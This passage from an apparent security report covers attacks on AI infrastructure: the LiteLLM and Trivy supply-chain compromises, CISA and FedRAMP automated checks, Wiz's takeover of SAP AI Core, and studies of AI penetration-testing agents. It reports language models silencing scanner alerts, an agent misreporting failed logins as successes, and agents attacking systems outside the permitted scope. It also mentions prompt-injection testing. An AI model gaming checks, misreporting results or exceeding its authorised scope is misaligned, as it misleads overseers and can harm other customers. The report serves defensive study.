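Scanners run automatically, often on every code change, and developers let them update themselves because old rules miss new flaws. Scanners also run inside build systems that hold credentials for cloud accounts and for publishing software. The altered trivy-action stole secrets before running the real scan, so developers saw the report they expected.

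Even a less popular scanner can be worth attacking. Wiz puts the visible public use of KICS's GitHub step at about 1% of trivy-action's. On 22 April, attackers used leftover credentials to publish a malicious KICS image (Checkmarx, 2026). According to *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (McCarthy, 2026), an automatic updater at Bitwarden, which makes a password manager, then fetched the image. The malware stole a publishing token, and the attackers released a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line program, which was downloaded 334 times in 93 minutes.

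A gateway attracts attackers because it stores model providers' keys, which Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, calls the most valuable in a company's AI systems. Gateways can also leak keys by accident. A week before the March attack, LiteLLM reported that a logging fault could write API keys in plain text to records that administrators could read.

### A second compromise in October

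After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline, isolating the security scans, moving releases to a separate repository and replacing its stored PyPI credentials with temporary ones. But on 21 October the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key committed to a public repository in May. The key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to both submit and approve the malicious packages.

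The compromised version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the container images stayed up for almost an hour longer. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the malware for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* and found that it, too, started when Python did. Cornelißen reports that this time it also copied the providers' keys from the gateway's database.

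### Controls against the two attacks

Pinning means installing one fixed version instead of the newest. Pinning an older version of Trivy in the scan script would have protected LiteLLM in March. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were protected because the image pins its components. But developers who had pinned trivy-action to a tag still received the malicious code, and GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. They needed to pin the commit hash, which is computed from the code and can't be reassigned to different code.

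Pinning a version also blocks later security fixes. In March, LiteLLM advised affected users to pin a safe version, such as 1.82.6, or a later verified release. Versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 turned out to have a flaw in the code that checks API keys, so anyone who stayed on 1.82.6 still had a vulnerable gateway.

PyPI suggests waiting before installing a new release, for example three days, with exceptions for security fixes. A three-day delay would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions in both March and October, since each was gone within hours. The delay works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In March, the first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload.

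Short-lived credentials would probably have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM. The attackers apparently stole its publishing credentials on 19 March and used them five days later, by which time a 15-minute token like the insurer's would have expired. Credentials that expire also stop working even if a clean-up misses them. Trivy's developers missed some credentials on 1 March, and McCarthy found that Checkmarx's Docker Hub login still worked 30 days after its first clean-up.

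However, short-lived tokens don't stop malware inside the publishing step, which can use a token at once. Bitwarden lost a trusted-publisher token, a type designed to be short-lived. Temporary credentials did not protect LiteLLM in October either, because the attackers got its own pipeline to publish for them.

The most direct protection in March would have been a separate identity for the scan job. A scanner has to read code but does not need to publish it. At LiteLLM, every step shared one environment, which Dholakia and Jaff list as a cause of the attack, along with the fixed credentials and the unpinned scanner. If the scan job had had its own identity and read access only, the tampered Trivy could still have copied the code, but it would not have had access to publishing credentials. LiteLLM had separated its scans by October, but the stolen tokens already let the attackers submit and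 approve a release.

Restricting outgoing traffic to a list of permitted domains would have closed the main route for stolen data in March. The tampered Trivy sent secrets to a misspelt version of Aqua Security's domain, and the malicious LiteLLM used an address that resembled LiteLLM's real one. Neither would have been on the list. As a fallback, if the Trivy malware found a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the encrypted secrets there. Many pipelines need access to GitHub, so the list would often have let this through.

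Signed releases could have exposed the March attacks, but only to users who checked the signatures. The attackers uploaded their LiteLLM release without using the project's release pipeline, so it would have lacked any signature that only the pipeline could make. The forged trivy-action code did lack the signatures on the original code, but users' pipelines ran it anyway.

The signature gave no protection in October because LiteLLM's real pipeline had signed the malicious version. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal, but this change would not have prevented the attack.

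### LiteLLM's certificates

TechInformed reported that LiteLLM advertised two security credentials at the time of the March attack. One was a SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor examines how a company's stated controls operated over a period. The other was certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Neither specifies how a build pipeline should install its scanner, so a competent auditor could have approved LiteLLM's access policies without reading the script that fetched Trivy. The attack therefore does not show that the certificates were false, but customers could learn little from them about the weakness behind the attack.

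LiteLLM's certificates are the subject of a separate dispute. According to Digital Today, LiteLLM had twice hired the start-up Delve to obtain certification. In *Delve*, an anonymous writer called deepdelver accuses the start-up of hosting pages that list security measures its clients never put in place. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* summarises further accusations, including identical audit reports, fabricated evidence and the use of unaccredited auditors.

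Delve and its founder deny the allegations, and the firm attributes the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. It offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. The attack on LiteLLM is not evidence for either side's account.

On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek both credentials again through another company, Vanta. Dholakia adds in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM was looking for independent auditors. It has since obtained an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report. LiteLLM's *Data Privacy and Security* lists that report, but not ISO 27001, in its answer about certification.

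### The case against scanning

If LiteLLM had not scanned its code, the attackers would probably not have obtained its publishing credentials in March, and the same goes for Bitwarden in April. Every security tool is more software that an attacker may take over, so a team has to weigh that risk against the faults the tool finds. These incidents show only the harm from scanning, because an attack that a scan prevents leaves no incident to report.

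But the attackers did not depend on scanners. LiteLLM's users lost secrets through a gateway, and the October attack started with an exposed key. A scanner that searches published code for secrets could have flagged that key at any time during the five months before the attack. The Trivy attack started with an unsafe setting in GitHub automation. PyPI recommends zizmor for finding such settings, and LiteLLM adopted it after March, but zizmor missed many weaknesses in the test of GitHub scanners described earlier.

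Aqua Security says its commercial product, which is based on Trivy, never included the malicious version. The product uses a separate copy of Trivy that lags behind the open-source releases and goes through a security review before each update. Other companies can take similar precautions with a scanner that only reads files by delaying its updates and running it without credentials.

The objection is stronger for scanners that inspect live cloud accounts, which need broad read access. Even if such a scanner cannot change settings or read stored passwords, an attacker who controlled it would learn how the company's systems are set up and where they are weak.

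## Two US government programmes of automated checks

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that co-signed the 2024 guidance, offers American organisations free scans of their systems from outside. These scans need no account on the system, so an intruder who takes over the scanner gets a list of faults but no credentials. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for government use. Its new version, FedRAMP 20x, accepts results from automated checks that providers run inside their own systems.

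### Free scans from outside

Governments at every level in the United States and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, can enrol in CISA's scanning. According to CISA's *Cyber Hygiene Services*, scanning usually begins within three business days of sign-up, and the first report follows within two weeks. The organisation then receives a weekly report of all findings and separate alerts for urgent ones, such as a risky service or a flaw that attackers already exploit. CISA's *Cyber Hygiene* fact sheet says the scanner looks for weak configurations as well as known flaws. A separate service examines public web applications and reports monthly.

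The network scan covers only fixed public addresses of the older IPv4 type, so it would miss a model server on a connection whose address changes, which is common with home internet. It also can't detect a vector database that is closed to the internet but open to everyone inside the company.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals* describes an analysis of nearly 3,500 organisations that enrolled before April 2022. A January 2025 CISA report analysed 7,791 critical infrastructure organisations that used the scans between August 2022 and August 2024. The two groups may include different kinds of organisation, so comparing their sizes does not give a reliable growth rate.

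CISA was still promoting the scans in early 2026, when it published a fact sheet with testimonials from water utilities, as WaterISAC's *CISA Releases Vulnerability Scanning Testimonial Fact Sheet* (2026) reports. But in September the agency ended six other free assessments because of its workload, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*. Healey (2026), in *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, says these assessments had helped companies understand their supply chain risks, their security controls and their readiness for incidents and ransomware. An outside scan cannot replace the assessments, because it doesn't test whether staff would know what to do in an attack. CISA has since begun a year-long review of its capabilities as it rebuilds after staff cuts, according to DiMolfetta (2026),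 in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

Companies can ignore the reports CISA sends them, but federal civilian agencies must by law obey its binding operational directives. CISA (2026) issued its newest directive on vulnerabilities, BOD 26-04, on 10 June. Agencies must keep CISA's scanning access open, confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter, and repair flaws by set deadlines from 7 December 2026.

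Four questions determine the deadline. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have exploited? Can strangers reach the machine over a public network? Can an attacker automate the whole attack? Does a successful attack give total control, or disclose everything on the system? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of answers, which fit into a smaller table:

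| Flaw and machine | Neither automatable nor total | Automatable only | Total only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on the list, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Not on the list, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| On the list, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| On the list, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders |

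For example, Ray's open job queue counts as both automatable and total, so an agency with an exposed dashboard would have three days to fix it, whether or not the flaw was on CISA's list. CISA's scan might report DeepSeek's open database as a risky service, but the directive sets deadlines for security updates, which would not add the missing password.

An agency can also gain time by taking a machine off the internet. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, this can extend the deadline from three days to 60 for an unlisted flaw that is automatable and gives total control. This is a sensible way to ration staff time, but it fits poorly with zero trust, because an intruder already inside the network could easily exploit such a flaw on an inference server for two months.

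The check for intruders has to start before the repair, because restarting a machine can erase traces in its memory. Under CISA's recommended schedule, as summarised by Inside Privacy, an agency works out within two hours of a flaw joining the list whether it needs to check for intruders. Staff then collect evidence and install critical patches within 24 hours, look for signs of intrusion by the end of the second day, and write a report by the end of the third.

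Even three days is long compared with the two to eight hours that the resellers of AI access described earlier took to test newly found services. CISA expects AI to shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched machines. The directive's force also depends on the consequences for agencies that miss a deadline. An earlier directive on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise lateness, according to SecurityWeek. BOD 26-04 replaces that directive and a 2019 directive on internet-facing systems.

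### Required settings for Microsoft 365

In December 2024, CISA issued *BOD 25-01*, a separate directive for misconfigurations in cloud services. It gave agencies until 21 February 2025 to list the cloud accounts it covers, until 25 April to install CISA's scanning tool, and until 20 June to apply the required settings. Agencies either connect the tool to CISA's monitoring system or send in the results quarterly in a machine-readable format.

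In September 2025 the list contained 51 settings, all for Microsoft 365. One requires between two and eight people to hold the most powerful administrator role. Others require a phishing-resistant login for every user, or make newly shared files visible only to named people. The email security company dmarcian says the baselines also cover Google Workspace.

None of the 51 settings concerns a model server, a vector database or a cloud storage account, so checking them would not have caught DeepSeek's mistake or Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak. The sharing rules still matter for AI assistants, because an assistant that can show employees anything they can open makes it much easier to find a folder accidentally shared with the whole agency.

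An agency can depart from a required setting if the official responsible for the system accepts the risk. The agency must then explain the exception in the scan results it sends to CISA, which keeps a deliberate exception from looking like an oversight. CISA drops any set of rules that it has not updated for a year. This avoids enforcing outdated advice, but if CISA lacks the staff to revise a set, agencies no longer have to follow it.

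### What a 40% reduction can prove

CISA says organisations that use its scanning typically reduce their "risk and exposure by 40%" within a year, and that most improve within 90 days. It does not explain how it combined risk and exposure into one number, or estimate what would have happened without the scans.

Suppose a group of organisations has 1,000 exposed services when it enrols and 600 a year later, a fall of 40%. If similar organisations that never enrolled went from 1,000 to 700, the scans would account for only 100 of the 400 repairs. The other 300 would have happened anyway as staff replaced old machines, installed routine updates and shut down services they no longer used.

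Organisations also choose when to enrol. One may enrol because it has just hired a security manager, who would have closed some of the services without CISA's help. Another may enrol after a bad incident, when its exposure is unusually high and likely to fall. The count can also fall without any repair if a department moves a service to an address that the organisation never gave to CISA.

CISA's analysis of the organisations enrolled before April 2022 found improvement on two of its performance goals, which are recommended basic security practices. Following a fixed group is better than comparing all users from one year to the next, because newcomers cannot change the average. But these organisations volunteered, and there is no unscanned group to compare them with. Federal agencies must enrol, which avoids self-selection but leaves no comparable agencies without scans.

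### Experiments with warnings

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes an early experiment on whether warning operators about a vulnerability leads them to fix it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software, became public in April 2014. Weeks later, the researchers found about 150,000 machines that were still vulnerable and warned a randomly chosen half of the operators more than a week before the other half. By the time the second group received its warning, 39.5% of the first had repaired their systems, compared with 26.8% of the second. The warning raised the repair rate by almost half, but most of the operators who received it had not yet acted.

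The main difficulty is often getting a report to someone who will read it. In *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites, and only 2,064 (5.8%) reached someone who read them. About 40% of those readers fixed the problem. Overall, the improvement over the control group was small, and 74.5% of the sites were still exploitable after a month. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues compared ways of contacting owners. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, and repeat messages did not lead to more repairs.

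The sender of a warning and the consequence it states also affect how many owners fix a fault. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2021) studied 4,754 websites with a privacy fault that could make their owners legally liable. Overall, 56.6% of the owners who were warned fixed it, compared with 9.2% of a control group. The rate was 76.3% for a letter from legal researchers about compliance and 33.9% for an email from computer scientists about privacy.

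Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with an internet provider to study infected devices in its customers' homes (*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, 2019). When the provider restricted a customer's connection and showed a warning, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days. Emails alone had no measurable effect compared with no warning. But 58% to 74% of infections disappeared without any warning, so a before-and-after study could have credited the emails with most of those recoveries.

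These experiments give good reason to think that CISA's scans help, since enrolled organisations have asked for the reports and supplied a working address. In DeepSeek's case, by contrast, Wiz wrote to every address it could find. The directives add a legal obligation, which resembles the most effective letters in Maass and colleagues' study. But the measured effects ranged from zero to about 67 percentage points, and none of the experiments tested a subscription service. CISA could measure the effect of its own reports by delaying the non-urgent ones for a few weeks for some randomly chosen new members and comparing repairs.

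### How a FedRAMP indicator works

Under Rev5, FedRAMP's older path, a provider describes in writing how it meets each required NIST security control, and an outside assessor examines the description and evidence. The consultancy Elevate Consult counts about 156 controls for less sensitive services and 410 for the most sensitive. Federal law requires the head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which houses FedRAMP, to find a way to automate such assessments.

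FedRAMP 20x replaces the written descriptions with key security indicators, which are short statements of results the provider must show. The number of indicators has varied between drafts and levels. AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counts 63 in 12 themes. Each indicator also cites the related older NIST controls, so an agency familiar with those controls can navigate the new list.

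An invented example shows how a provider might demonstrate an indicator that requires limits on outgoing traffic:

1. The provider writes a program that lists every server and reads its network rules.
2. It defines failure in advance, for instance any inference server that can send data to an address outside the permitted list.
3. The program runs every day and saves the results in a format that other software can read.
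4. An outside assessor reads the program and checks that its list of servers is complete and its definition of failure makes sense.
5. FedRAMP and the agencies see the latest result, the history and the assessor's comments.

If an engineer removes the limit on outgoing traffic the day after a yearly audit, the next audit may find the fault 364 days later, whereas the daily program would find it within a day. Rev5 providers also scan for vulnerabilities every month, which may shorten the delay, but those scans would not necessarily report the missing limit.

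Some indicators are much harder to check with a program. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires the provider to keep reviewing how effective its security training is, including training for developers and for staff in high-risk roles. A program can count who finished the course, but judging whether a developer now writes safer code takes a person or a much more ambitious test.

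### The assessor's new job

FedRAMP tested the approach in two pilots. The first, for services that handle less sensitive data, ended with 12 provisional approvals, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP 20x Pilot*. The second extended the approach to the Moderate level, the most common one, and ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) reports that reviews in the second pilot went much faster when the assessor had read the provider's test programs, when those programs defined failure clearly, and when the assessor's comments appeared beside the results.

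An assessor on 20x therefore needs to understand code as well as policy documents. FedRAMP found that assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how much to test and how deeply. Until they have firmer guidance, two assessors could approve the same program after very different amounts of work, and an agency could not tell which approval was more thorough.

FedRAMP also concluded that providers can build automated checks into their existing tools and that the approach adapts easily to higher levels of security. But the participants were not typical, because only prioritised AI services, a few critical services and providers that had passed the first pilot could apply. The critical services included companies that sell compliance software, which probably find automated evidence easier to produce than most. The recap covers the speed and quality of reviews but not whether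 approved services suffer fewer intrusions.

### AI services at the front of the queue

GSA (2025) announced in August that FedRAMP would review AI services first. The priority changes only the order of review. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP AI Prioritization* describes a 60-day path to a 20x approval at the Low level for conversational AI services that meet six conditions, including evidence of demand from agencies. Knox, which sells help with FedRAMP approval, says most applicants fail at least one condition.

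OpenAI has since gained Moderate-level approval through 20x for its managed products, as Developments Today's *OpenAI Clears a Key Federal Security Milestone* reports. Each agency still decides whether to use them.

The second pilot gives a rough idea of how long approval takes at that level. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions. It approved the first cohort, which had room for three providers, on 6 March 2026, 108 days after the pilot opened. By 27 April, 160 days after the opening, it had approved six more, so at most nine of the 14 had succeeded. Individual reviews may have been shorter, since providers did not all submit on the first day.

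These times do not show whether 20x is faster than Rev5. FedRAMP (2025) had already cut the final Rev5 review to under 30 days, but that review starts only after the provider has written its documents and the assessor has finished. A fair comparison would measure both paths from the day a provider starts preparing.

### The rules in late 2026

FedRAMP finished its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June and opened 20x beyond the pilots. The rules replace the old impact levels with certification classes, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services*. Knox Systems says FedRAMP began taking 20x submissions for Class A, a pilot class, on 3 August and for Classes B and C on 31 August. Class D services, which handle the most sensitive data, still have to use Rev5, though FedRAMP hopes to start a 20x pilot for them by March 2027.

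This excludes some of the AI systems whose faults would do the most harm. Elevate Consult says AI services that handle law enforcement, emergency, financial or health data generally need Class D. For now, an assistant that searches police records generally has to use the older path, even though one that drafts press releases can qualify through continuously tested indicators.

Both paths get stricter rules on vulnerabilities from 7 December 2026, when the deadlines in CISA's directive take effect. FedRAMP had planned to give providers until June 2027, but after CISA issued the directive, it decided that the monthly scans most Rev5 services rely on were "insufficient" (FedRAMP, 2026). A flaw that appears just after a monthly scan could go unnoticed for weeks, long past a three-day deadline.

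Providers must now judge whether each flaw is reachable from the internet and likely to be exploited, and must assume that an attack can be automated unless they have evidence that it cannot. In CISA's table, that assumption cuts the deadline for an exposed, unlisted flaw that gives an attacker total control from 14 days to three. A provider may also reduce the danger without fully repairing the flaw, for example by cutting off access from the internet. Services that don't comply can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan that every agency will see. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

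Certification covers the provider, but agencies must also run their own checks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Cybersecurity* (2026) that some of the agencies it reviewed did not fully carry out continuous monitoring of their cloud security controls. Some also had no documented plan for responding to or recovering from an incident.

### Meeting the indicator and missing its purpose

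Under 20x, each provider writes the test it has to pass. A provider under pressure to win a contract could define failure narrowly or omit from the inventory any servers likely to fail, and its results would show steady success. This can happen without bad faith. The language models that silenced Checkov alerts did so because it was easier than removing the permissions that triggered them.

FedRAMP argues that letting providers design their own tests helps them escape "checkbox compliance", in which a team fills in a form and learns nothing. This argument has some merit, since a provider knows its own system better than the people who write a standard checklist. FedRAMP also expects clear failure criteria, and assessors can read the code and follow the results over time. These measures should catch a crude trick, such as a program that always reports success. They are less likely to catch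 a test that works properly but checks the wrong thing, especially while assessors are unsure how deeply to look.

Results are also harder to compare when each provider designs its own tests. CISA's Microsoft 365 tool applies the same rules to every agency, so a failure means the same thing at each one. Under 20x, one provider may pass an easy test while another fails a demanding one. Giving agencies the test programs along with the results would help, although agencies would need staff who can read them.

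A different objection, specific to AI, is that FedRAMP wrote the indicators for cloud services in general and added no requirements for models when it prioritised AI services. The indicators can reveal an exposed database or a weak login at an AI provider, the kinds of fault behind many of the incidents described so far. They offer much less assurance about prompt injection, so an agency that wants to know how an assistant would respond to hidden instructions has to test the assistant directly.

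## SAP AI Core and penetration tests of AI platforms

SAP AI Core is a cloud service on which companies train and run AI models. In early 2024, researchers at the security company Wiz tested it from an ordinary customer's account. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how they took control of the whole service, including other customers' files and cloud keys.

### From one customer's job to the whole cluster

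A customer of AI Core submits a file that describes a job, and SAP's Kubernetes cluster starts a container to run the customer's code. Wiz could therefore run its own program inside SAP's systems without exploiting a flaw. Two checks were supposed to confine the program. An admission controller examined the job's settings, and a sidecar proxy filtered the program's traffic to keep it off the internal network.

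The admission controller blocked the most obviously dangerous settings, such as running as root, but it allowed two others. Together, these made it possible to reach the internal services in the table, none of which required a login.

| Boundary | Why it failed | What Wiz could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Admission controller and traffic filter | A job could run under the proxy's own identity, which the filter exempted, and could read the proxy's access token | The internal network and its configuration |
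| Log store | It returned its settings, including cloud keys, to any program that asked | Logs from SAP's services and from customers' jobs |
| Six shared file stores | They accepted any connection from inside the network | Customers' code and training data, in a folder for each customer |
| Installation server, read access | It accepted any connection from inside the network | Passwords for SAP's internal stores of container images and software |
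| Installation server, write access | It installed software with full rights for any program that asked | Control of the cluster, including customers' secrets |

The last step could have done the most damage. Customers give AI Core the keys to their accounts at Amazon and elsewhere so that it can fetch their data. Wiz had stored such keys in its own AI Core account, and after taking over the cluster it could read them in plain text. An attacker could have used other customers' keys to enter systems that SAP doesn't run. The passwords from the installation server also allowed changes to SAP's container images, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in software that SAP would later run for everyone.

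Chandramouli and Butcher's first condition for an enforcement point is that no request can bypass it. SAP's traffic filter did not meet this condition because the program it was meant to restrict could run as the proxy. Behind the filter, the cluster was one implicit trust zone. Wiz concludes that stronger protection on the internal services could have turned a complete takeover into a minor incident. That seems right, since requiring a login on the installation server would have been enough to block the last two steps.

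A scanner inside the cluster could have flagged the services that required no login, but it probably would not have shown how urgent the problem was, because the traffic filter appeared to keep customers from reaching those services. Wiz tested the filter and found that customers could get past it.

### SAP's repairs

Wiz reported its findings on 25 January 2024, and SAP replied two days later. On 16 February SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets. Twelve days later Wiz bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP finished the repairs on 15 May, 111 days after the first report, as SecurityWeek also reported. Wiz published its account in July. SAP acknowledged the research on its website and says the logs from its own services were not sensitive. Wiz says the research compromised no customer data.

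If Wiz had stopped after its first report, SAP might have considered the problem solved in February. Checking only that the original route was closed would have missed the two new flaws, so a test needs a second round in which the testers attack the repairs.

### The same fault at other providers

SC Magazine reported that SAP AI Core was the third AI service where Wiz found weak separation between customers, after Hugging Face and Replicate. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can upload and run. Wiz uploaded a model in pickle, a file format that can run code when loaded, and the code ran on Hugging Face's servers. A malicious model could then have gained more privileges and reached other customers' models. A malicious app could also have taken control of the shared system that builds customers' apps, and therefore of the software those customers receive.

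All three services ran customers' code beside other customers' data. Wiz's researchers consider AI services especially prone to this fault because loading an uploaded model can run untrusted code, even though a provider may think of the model as a file to store.

Calcalistech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* quotes Wiz's advice to isolate customers from each other and divide the network into segments. Hugging Face also adopted Wiz's scanning products, so the research also served as advertising for Wiz. A provider can follow the advice without buying those products by giving each customer a separate virtual or physical machine, but it then shares fewer of its expensive processors between customers.

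Keeping customers separate also depends on the underlying software. In July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of its host machine and any other customer's work there. A month later Wiz disclosed flaws in Nvidia's Triton inference server that could let someone take over the server without logging in. The Ollama memory leak of 2026 is a similar flaw.

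### Planning a test of an AI deployment

The insurance company from the earlier examples might test its claims assistant as follows. Many of the precautions come from a test of a live university network described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

1. The company lists the systems the testers may attack and authorises the work in writing. It needs permission from any cloud provider or supplier whose systems are on the list. Lin and colleagues put such third parties out of bounds.
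2. It chooses the starting access. An outsider's view tests the gateway, a claims analyst's account tests the policy behind it, and a notebook inside the cluster tests what happens after a break-in. Wiz started with a customer account, and the university's testers had student accounts.
3. It sets goals that can be proved without harm, such as copying a dummy file from the weights storage or reading an invented customer's record from the vector database.
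4. It bans dangerous methods and names someone who can stop the test. The university prohibited disruption of services, permanent deletion, account lockouts and phishing. Even a large network scan can overload a server.
5. The testers map the systems, look for weaknesses, and use each success to look for the next. They record evidence for every finding.
6. The company repairs the faults, and the testers try to get around the repairs.

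The access that testers start with can determine the result of a penetration test. SAP AI Core's customers could run code on the cluster on their first day. Testers who started with only SAP's public website would have had to find their own way to do so, and might have reported that AI Core was secure.

Unlike a scan, a penetration test can also show whether anyone notices the intruder. The university's test did not measure this because the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked.

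### Testing the model's answers

Companies sell two different services as AI penetration tests, and buyers can easily confuse them. One tests the infrastructure, as Wiz did at SAP without querying a model. The other tests the model's answers, for example by hiding an instruction in a contract and checking whether the assistant reveals another customer's details. GBHackers' *AI-As-A-Service Providers Vulnerability Let Attackers Perform Cross-Tenant Attacks* distinguishes three targets: the model, which malicious input can mislead; the application, where careless code can mishandle the model's output; and the servers, which a malicious model file can attack.

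These tests need different evidence. Copying the dummy file from the weights storage once proves that the fault is real. A hidden instruction may fail many times before the model follows it, so the tester has to report its success rate. If an instruction works in 3% of attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has a 74% chance of never seeing it work.

The insurer needs both tests, and a contract that promises only an "AI penetration test" leaves open which one it will get.

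### What a clean report can prove

Lin and colleagues had ten security professionals test a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines, for up to ten hours each. The university already scanned for known flaws every month and set deadlines for repairs. The professionals still found 49 different vulnerabilities, and each found at least one that gave control of a system. The monthly scans may already have found some of the 49, with repairs still pending.

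Most of these vulnerabilities appeared in only one or two testers' reports. The two most productive testers found 13 each, or 27% of the total, and the average was about seven, or 14%. The true shares were lower by an unknown amount, because the total leaves out the faults that all ten testers missed.

Given these numbers, a clean report can prove little. Suppose a system has five serious faults, and a tester has a 14% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that the tester finds none is 0.86⁵, or 47%. Three testers working separately would all find nothing about 10% of the time. The insurer's odds should be better, because a small deployment is easier to search than 8,000 machines and most commercial tests last one to two weeks.

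### ARTEMIS against ten professionals

Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the university's network. In their own system, ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other models working in parallel, and a separate step checks findings before submission. They tried two versions and scored each finding on its severity and the technical skill it required.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score | Cost per hour |
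|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with models from several companies | 9 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 | 97% | 61.2 | About $60 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 6 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |

The more expensive version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The price of $18 an hour, which appears near that result in the study's summary, is for the cheaper version, which only roughly matched the middle of the group. The more expensive version cost almost as much per hour as an average American tester earns. Clients pay more than a tester's salary, so an agent could still save them money, but its price covers only the use of the models and not the time of the two people who watched the agents and the network throughout.

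Agents and people missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page that ARTEMIS could not operate properly. ARTEMIS broke into an old server that every professional had missed because their browsers refused to open its outdated page. It also reported failed logins as successful after misreading a redirect to the login page.

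### Newer tests of AI agents

The models in that study date from 2025. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in December 2026 two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. A practice network has no real users to disturb, so the result doesn't show how the models would behave on a live one, but it suggests that older studies underestimate what the best agents can now do.

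*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 40 testers, matched in pairs by experience, in which one member of each pair had an AI assistant. Each tester had eight hours on an identical laboratory network. Testers with the assistant made 15.3 valid findings on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers found a weakness on an internal machine, compared with three of the other 20.

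The same AI working alone made 22 findings, more than either group's average, but it never got past the outer part of the network. At SAP, such an agent might have listed many flaws without reaching the customers' data. The researchers ran it alone only once, with a fairly light model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so a stronger agent might have gone further. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar weakness from a review of 111 studies: agents lose track of passwords, sessions and routes between the stages of an attack. Wiz's route through SAP depended on carrying a token and several passwords from one stage to the next.

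The assistant did not replace human skill. A tester without AI got the highest individual score, and the unaided group found 16 weaknesses, 11 of them serious, that no assisted tester found. Together the two groups found 120 different weaknesses, and the agent alone found eight more.

A study by NetSPI and Synack also favours combining human testers with AI agents. *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the companies ran 22 agent set-ups on five web applications and compared them with 425 human assessments. The best model found 44% of the known faults, compared with 49% for entry-level testers. On one application, experts and agents each found 23 of 26 kinds of fault, and together they found all 26. NetSPI and Synack sell penetration tests by human experts, so they benefit from this conclusion, but Yu and colleagues, who sell no such product, reached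 a similar one.

Agents also create work for the people who check their findings. In one of the companies' tests, an agent reading an application's source code produced 87 findings for 32 known faults. At least 55 of the findings were therefore false, duplicates or new discoveries, and a person had to work out which.

### Agents outside the agreed scope

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, testers with AI made 505 attempts on machines or networks outside the permitted area, compared with eight by testers without it. Four people made 87% of the 505 attempts, but 15 of the 20 testers with AI made at least one, compared with two of the 20 without it. The agent working alone made 73 such attempts. On a shared AI platform, an attempt like this could hit another customer's model.

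Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-scope actions by their agents. An observer for every session could stop the agent, shut down its machine or cut its connection. Yu and colleagues' testers were also present and could intervene, so having a person nearby is not enough to prevent out-of-scope actions. One of the 167 people in their survey explained that an agent may lose its instructions about limits when it condenses a long conversation to save space.

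The insurer can apply least privilege to the testing agent instead of relying on its memory. It can place the agent behind a firewall that only allows traffic to the listed systems, and give it accounts with no rights elsewhere.

### How often to test

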